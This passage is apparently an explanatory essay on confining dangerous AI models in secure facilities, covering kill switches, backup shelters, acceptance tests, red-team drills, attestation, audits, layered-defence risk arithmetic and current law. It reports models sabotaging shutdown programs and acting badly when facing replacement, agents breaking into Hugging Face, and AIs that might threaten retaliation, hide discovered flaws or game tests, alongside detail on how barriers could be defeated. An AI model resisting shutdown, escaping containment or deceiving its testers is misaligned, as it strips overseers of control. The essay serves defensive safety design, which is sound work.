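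Restarting an AI is at least as dangerous as hesitating to shut it down. Conitzer worries that after a safety system stops an AI, people will turn the AI back on and make the safety system harder to trigger. Operators should have to explain the cause of the shutdown in writing before they vote on a restart. Gruetzemacher also recommends restarting machines in a limited diagnostic mode and keeping them in it until people have confirmed that the threat is gone.

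Another objection is that a capable AI would act before anyone could stop it. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that several language models sabotaged a program that was about to switch them off, sometimes even when the researchers had told them to allow it. Those models could edit the program, but a confined AI has no way to reach a spring-loaded switch on a separate circuit. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect a superintelligence to try disabling the kill switch, threatening retaliation or moving somewhere the switch can't reach. They think its easiest method would be to persuade people to give up the switch.

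Conitzer proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down. It would run inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox would be made weak enough for an AI with dangerous abilities to break out, press the switch and shut itself down. The design is attractive because a working switch would serve the AI's goal. But Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might first create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world. The method also depends on training the AI to have the right goal, and confinement facilities are needed because nobody can be sure that such training has worked.

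Finally, an attacker could use the kill switch to sabotage the facility. A rival state could bribe three of Guillotine's administrators or feed false data to the detectors, and a criminal could threaten to feed them false data unless the operators paid. The operators can limit the damage by requiring people at two separate places to arm the destructive equipment before it will work, and by locking it so that it can't be triggered while anyone is inside. A small site could do without fire and explosives. It could erase its keys in an emergency and send the disks to a shredder later, so the operators would lose a few days' work at most if a saboteur triggered the switch.

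### Keeping an AI in a shelter

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think shutting down an AI need not be permanent. They propose "ASI Shelters" (artificial superintelligence shelters), probably run by governments, in which AI systems could keep protected backups. If people ever had to remove AI from the world's computers, the cooperative systems would survive in the shelters under human control. They hope this would also persuade AI systems in hiding to come forward and accept the law.

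A shelter that stores a backup of an AI gives it less reason to fight a shutdown, if it cares about survival and believes the backup will be kept. People would also find it easier to order a shutdown, because they could recover useful work afterwards. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede that some of their measures might be unethical if the AI is sentient, and keeping a backup at least avoids an irreversible wrong.

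Anthropic has already adopted part of this idea. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. But the released models were already in commercial use, so keeping their weights adds little danger.

A shelter for a model that needed a confinement facility would be a second place to guard for decades. Thieves would know that it contained valuable weights, and each new government or company director could decide to revive the AI. An AI that expected to be revived might also take more risks. The safest version would be an encrypted disk in a vault, with no computer that could run it and the key split among people in different institutions. This would preserve the AI without letting it do anything, which may be less than Wittkotter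 and Yampolskiy's cooperative systems would accept. If the AI had already tried to escape, the custodians would have to weigh its value as evidence against the risk that someone would eventually reassemble the key.

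## Testing and licensing the finished facility

Before anyone brings in a dangerous model, an inspector has to check whether the finished building works as designed. The inspector should not work for the operator, who will have spent years and a lot of money on the building and will be impatient to start. One type of US nuclear reactor licence offers a useful precedent. The company and the regulator agree on several hundred inspections and tests before construction begins, with a pass mark for each, so nobody can quietly lower the standard when the project runs late.

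A regulator could license an AI facility in stages, first to build it, then to run a harmless model in it for several months, and only then to load a dangerous one. BSL-4 laboratories repeat their main tests every year. An AI facility should probably repeat its own more often, and whenever a more capable model arrives, because its contents will change much faster than a laboratory's.

### Acceptance tests

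The inspector can test most of the barriers separately, with no AI in the building.

| Barrier | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Radio shielding | Transmit inside the closed room with the machines running, and measure outside | The signal is at least 100 dB weaker at every frequency |
| One-way link | Feed data into the receiving end for a day | None of it reaches the sending end |
| Slow outgoing line | Give an engineer full control of the software and ask for the fastest possible transfer | The line never exceeds its rated speed |
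| Supervisor's private memory | Run a hostile program on the AI's processors that tries to read a marked file there | The program reads nothing |
| Power switch | Cut the control wire, then the mains, then the heartbeat signal | The accelerators lose power every time |
| Key erasure | Erase the key to a test disk and send the disk to an outside laboratory | The laboratory recovers nothing |
| Reset between experiments | Fill every memory and storage chip with a marker, reset the machines and search for it | No trace of the marker remains |

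The last test checks whether staff can restore the hardware to its original state after each experiment, as Babcock and colleagues require. An AI that could rewrite the built-in software of a disk or network card might leave something there for its successor. Babcock and colleagues also want every run to be repeatable, so that researchers who notice something odd can add instruments and run the AI again on the same inputs with the same result. Many GPU programs are not repeatable, because the chips add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which slightly changes the rounding. Engineers can usually force a fixed order, but this slows the program.

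Testing each part separately misses faults that appear only when the parts work together. A shielded door may pass its test and then stand open for an hour while technicians wheel in a rack. For the final acceptance test, staff should run the whole facility for several weeks with random numbers in place of the model's weights, and the test should include a delivery, a repair, a shift change and a power cut. The inspector could also hide a marked file among the random numbers and pay a team to try to get it out of the facility.

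If a switch works in every one of *n* independent trials, the inspector can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a year of weekly shutdown drills without a failure, that limit is about 6%. Showing the 99.9% reliability required of a flight-termination system would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A technician could run that many in about two days with a spare switch on a bench, but running them as daily drills with the real staff would take more than eight years.

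### Mock attacks and shutdown drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. An AI facility needs the same kind of exercise to test its guards, and a second in which an employee with a valid badge tries to smuggle a memory card out or a wireless chip in.

Testing also requires a person to act as the AI. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues suggested giving a security researcher access only to what the AI could reach, to see what the researcher could do. This should expose flaws that a skilled person can find, but a more capable AI may find others.

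OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models as attackers. They continuously try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend using partly trained models for such attacks, and attacking every service that the model could access, such as a stored copy of the internet.

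These models are probably the best attackers available, but a model that breaks through during a test has escaped. The guidelines therefore call for a safety analysis before testing. In a confinement facility, inspectors could let the model attack one inner barrier while all the outer ones stay shut, so that it remains confined if it succeeds. The model might also find a flaw and not report it, so inspectors could plant a few flaws of their own and see how many it reports.

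Shutdown drills should measure the time from the first alarm until the AI stops. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In 35 seconds an AI could send about 70 pages of text over a 50-kilobit-per-second line, or 4.4 gigabytes over a gigabit line.

People usually take longer to order a stop than the machine takes to carry it out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system was meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they had to pause the work. In that hour, an AI could send more than half the weights of Llama 3.1 over a gigabit line.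 By November, OpenAI had also set research work to stop automatically if its monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

Drills can themselves be dangerous. Turchin points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a simulated accident. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout, and had disabled several safety systems for the test. An AI facility should never switch off one safeguard to test another while a dangerous model is loaded.

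### Seals and searches for added hardware

Because the AI could persuade a technician to change the hardware, Mickens and colleagues want enclosures that resist tampering and reveal it when it happens. International nuclear inspectors use seals made from a loop of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which creates a pattern of light that is hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks that it still matches on the next visit. Mickens and colleagues also cite sensors that measure a circuit's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, which changes when somebody attaches a probe or a chip.

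A seal protects only the box it closes, so inspectors need another way to find hardware that someone has added elsewhere. They need a complete record of the building from before the AI arrived, with X-ray images of every circuit board and photographs of every cable. A detector that makes semiconductors re-emit a radio signal can find electronics hidden in walls and furniture, even if the electronics are switched off. The detector is useless next to a server because the server itself is full of semiconductors.

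Inspectors can open both servers at a two-server site, but in a cluster of 2,048 they would have to open a sample. If someone had tampered with ten servers, inspectors who opened a random 10% of the cluster would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. A single tampered server may be enough for an escape, and the same inspection would have a 10% chance of finding it.

### Remote attestation

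Inspectors can't read the software on a chip by looking at it. Guillotine requires hardware that supports remote attestation, a way for one computer to prove to another what software it has loaded. It typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
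3. The computer that wants proof sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprints.
4. The other computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, as the changing code in a heartbeat does. In Guillotine, the control console makes this check before it sends a model to the machine. Mickens and colleagues suggest that regulators could also check running systems from audit computers on the network. An air-gapped facility has no such network, but an inspector could carry the random number in and the signed answer out on paper.

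Guillotine's supervisor identifies itself to outside computers with a digital certificate that an AI regulator has issued and signed. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, so that confined models can't work together to improve themselves. A regulator could use such a certificate as a licence that expires. If the supervisor required a current certificate to start a model, an operator who refused an inspection would lose the use of the machine within months.

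Attestation shows that the approved supervisor is running, but that supervisor may still have flaws. Attestation also depends on the secrecy of the chip's key. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor with a device that cost less than $1,000 and fitted between a memory module and the motherboard. An operator with the key could forge any answer the inspector wanted to see. Attestation therefore cannot replace the search for added hardware such as this device.

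### Audits and reduced liability

Mickens and colleagues want the law to require in-person audits. Auditors would check the enclosures and confirm that the operator maintains the machinery for cutting the cables and destroying the installation, since nobody uses that machinery in normal operation. The proposal draws on inspections under nuclear arms treaties and audits of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Certificate authorities create their most important keys in scripted, recorded ceremonies with a witness present. Arms inspectors arrive at short notice, which gives the inspected country little time to hide anything.

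A confinement facility could use both methods, though each visit brings more people and instruments into the building. The inspectors' equipment could contain a transmitter, and the operator's equipment could give false readings. One solution is to buy two identical instruments, let the inspectors choose one at random for the visit, and let the operator take the other apart.

Confinement raises the cost of running a model, so Mickens and colleagues also propose "safe harbor" clauses, which would reduce an owner's legal liability for harm caused despite following best practice. The incentive would be strongest for moderate accidents. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so reducing its liability for one would add little incentive.

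Reducing liability for owners who pass inspection shifts part of the cost of an accident to the victims, and it rewards owners for passing rather than for being safe. US nuclear law also limits what reactor owners have to pay, but it makes them fund a pool of about $16 billion for victims. An AI law could reduce liability for owners who pass inspection, require them to fund a similar pool, and withdraw the protection from any owner who hid a fault from the inspectors.

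### Adding up the layers

After these tests, the inspector has to judge whether the whole facility is safe enough. Many dangerous industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. For a confinement facility, one claim might be that nobody can copy the weights in less than ten years. The operator would support it with the speed test on the outgoing line, the records of searches and the list of every disk in the building. The inspector would then challenge the weakest part of the argument.

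Combining the separate results into one probability is harder. Turchin gives the standard calculation. If four independent layers of defence each fail 10% of the time, the probability that all four fail together is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats every layer, such as a corrupt director or a flaw in a chip that all the layers use. If *n* layers each fail with probability *p*, and a share *β* of the failures has a common cause, the total is roughly:

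*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The common cause contributes 0.5% and the independent failures only 0.008%, so the total is about fifty times Turchin's figure.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all four layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% |

If common causes account for 5% of failures, even ten layers would fail about 0.5% of the time. Halving that share would halve the risk, so a builder with four layers should make them less alike before adding a fifth. The inspector can help by listing everything any two layers have in common, such as a supplier, a power cable, a software library or a manager. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the share for AI confinement. The true share could be much higher, because a capable AI would deliberately search for common causes.

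Turchin also considers about 30 weak measures that each fail 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, all 30 fail together 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰). If 5% of each measure's failures come from a shared cause, all 30 fail together 5.4% of the time, and adding more measures cannot reduce this below 4.5%.

The failure rates are also guesses, and Turchin cites a warning by the researcher Anders Sandberg that multiplying typical values can give a misleading result. For example, suppose the inspector thinks each of the four layers fails 10% of the time on average, but the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19% for all of them. The chance that all four fail is about 0.065%, more than six times the 0.01% found by multiplying the averages, because almost all of the risk comes from the 19% case.

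### Limiting the number of uses

Turchin argues that a powerful AI doesn't need to be perfectly safe if people use it rarely. A self-driving car that makes one decision a second has to get about 3.6 billion decisions right to drive for a million hours without a fatal error. An AI that answers a thousand important questions has a much lower standard to meet. If each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance that none causes one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

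A 10% chance of disaster is still very high. US regulators use a similar figure for reactors, about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation, but most such accidents would do limited harm outside the plant.

The result is also very sensitive to the risk per use. Suppose each question gives the AI one attempt to get through the four layers described above. If the layers are independent, the risk per question is Turchin's 1 in 10,000, and the chance of surviving 1,000 questions is about 90%. With a 5% common-cause share, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and the risk of disaster reaches 10% after about 20 questions. Even at Turchin's rate, a public service that answered a million questions a day would have about 100 disasters a day.

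A licence could limit the number of questions put to the AI, and a counter in the supervisor's hardware could enforce the limit. The regulator would have to define "question" carefully, since one request might set off weeks of computation. Turchin suggests asking the AI to write a simpler program, for example one that searches for drugs, so that people use the AI only once. That moves much of the risk into the program, which somebody must check before running it elsewhere.

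The calculation also assumes that every question is equally risky. An AI that wanted to escape could answer 900 questions honestly and wait for one that gave it an opportunity, so a record of honest answers is weak evidence that the next one will be honest.

### What tests cannot settle

Babcock and colleagues note that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably have an incentive to pass, even if it lacks the quality being tested for. They also point out that a test of whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Turchin would start with less intelligent systems that can't improve themselves quickly. This is sensible, but at each step the operators have to extrapolate from the strongest model they have tested to a stronger one. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds for blocking them, according to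 The Indian Express.

The building's software has a similar problem, because inspectors can find only the flaws they know how to look for. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing and virtual-machine software. They found that a critical flaw had been discovered within the previous two years in every major product they checked. They argue that confidence in a container comes only with time and careful review by many independent experts, and they wanted to start this process decades before anyone needed the container.

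Publishing the design would attract the most reviewers, but it might end up in the AI's training data, and Mickens and colleagues want to keep the AI from learning how its container works. A compromise would be to show the design to a few hundred vetted experts and pay them for each flaw they find.

There is also a mathematical argument that no amount of checking can be enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, imagine a perfect checker that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether running the program will harm people. They prove that nobody can build one, using Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop:

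1. Take any program that runs in isolation and harms nobody.
2. Write a second program that runs the first one and, if it stops, harms people.
3. The second program is harmful if and only if the first one stops.
4. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. People can still prove that one particular program is safe, as engineers did for some properties of seL4, or block everything they can't check. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as preventing a superintelligence from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise, so their proof doesn't rule out a facility that sometimes blocks harmless messages. They object that an AI restricted to programs that people can verify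 would be of no use against problems such as epidemics and climate change.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the task to finding a "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, nobody had settled the question for programs with five internal states. An online collaboration did so in 2024, 35 years after two researchers had found the winning program. People can therefore solve individual cases of a problem that has no general solution, but even a case involving tiny programs can take decades. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people safely run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, though they doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence.

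Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* that the proof assumes safeguards inside the AI's own code and a need to predict its behaviour, and that it does not apply to safeguards in the environment around the software. They are right about walls and switches, because an inspector can certify that a switch cuts the power or that a line carries at most 50 kilobits per second, and neither depends on what the AI intends.

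The reply is much weaker for the check on outgoing messages, although that check is also outside the AI's code. A reviewer deciding whether a program written by the AI is safe to run elsewhere faces the same problem as the imaginary checker. The reviewer can stay safe only by rejecting anything too complicated to verify, which may include many of the AI's most valuable answers.

### What companies have promised

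Most leading AI companies have published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from AI and older high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

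One group of criteria concerned containment. Stelling and colleagues use the term to mean information security that prevents a model from being stolen or escaping, not a special building. Amazon scored 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver zero. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check that their containment was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, a promise an independent inspector would need before starting work.

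The scores measure what companies promise in their documents and how precisely, so they don't show which company is safest. Amazon did well partly because it described its security in nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. Some companies have also changed their policies since.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, which argues that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It also recommended storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover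 only this kind of training, not the later use of the models.

In its November post, OpenAI goes further and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release, and it concludes from the Hugging Face incident that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. These measures bring OpenAI's research clusters closer to a confinement facility, but the company makes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. The reviewers it names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

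### What the law requires

No published law appears to require developers to confine a dangerous AI in a special building. The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S et al., 2026) dates the rules for general-purpose models to August 2025. As adopted, the Act also gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to demand documents, evaluate models, fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

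These powers are poorly suited to a confinement facility. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts national security and some pure research. A model that never leaves a laboratory might therefore fall outside the rules, however dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the Act, likewise applies to models it has released but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

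The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues describe how California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company could therefore be fined for not building a confinement facility only if its framework had promised one.

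On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. An external auditor could inspect a facility, but there is no official standard yet for doing so.

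### Shared test centres

A government could build one secure test centre and make developers bring their models to it. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems, before release, through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed an international consortium that would develop and test systems in one place.

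Sharing a facility would spread its cost. Turchin expects a complete containment system to take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and to cost billions of dollars, and he warns that new forms of AI could make it obsolete immediately. He thinks such a system could be useful if countries developed AI in one long international project like Cern, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has suggested. A centre that only tests finished models would be much cheaper. If ten frontier models a year each needed a month of tests, a single rack of modern chips might be enough.

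Developers would have to hand over their model weights, their most valuable property, and the centre would become an obvious target for spies. Developers could deliver the weights on an encrypted disk and keep part of the key, so that the centre could load the model only while their representative was present. A test centre could stop the release of a dangerous model, but like any site for finished models, it could not stop one from escaping during training.
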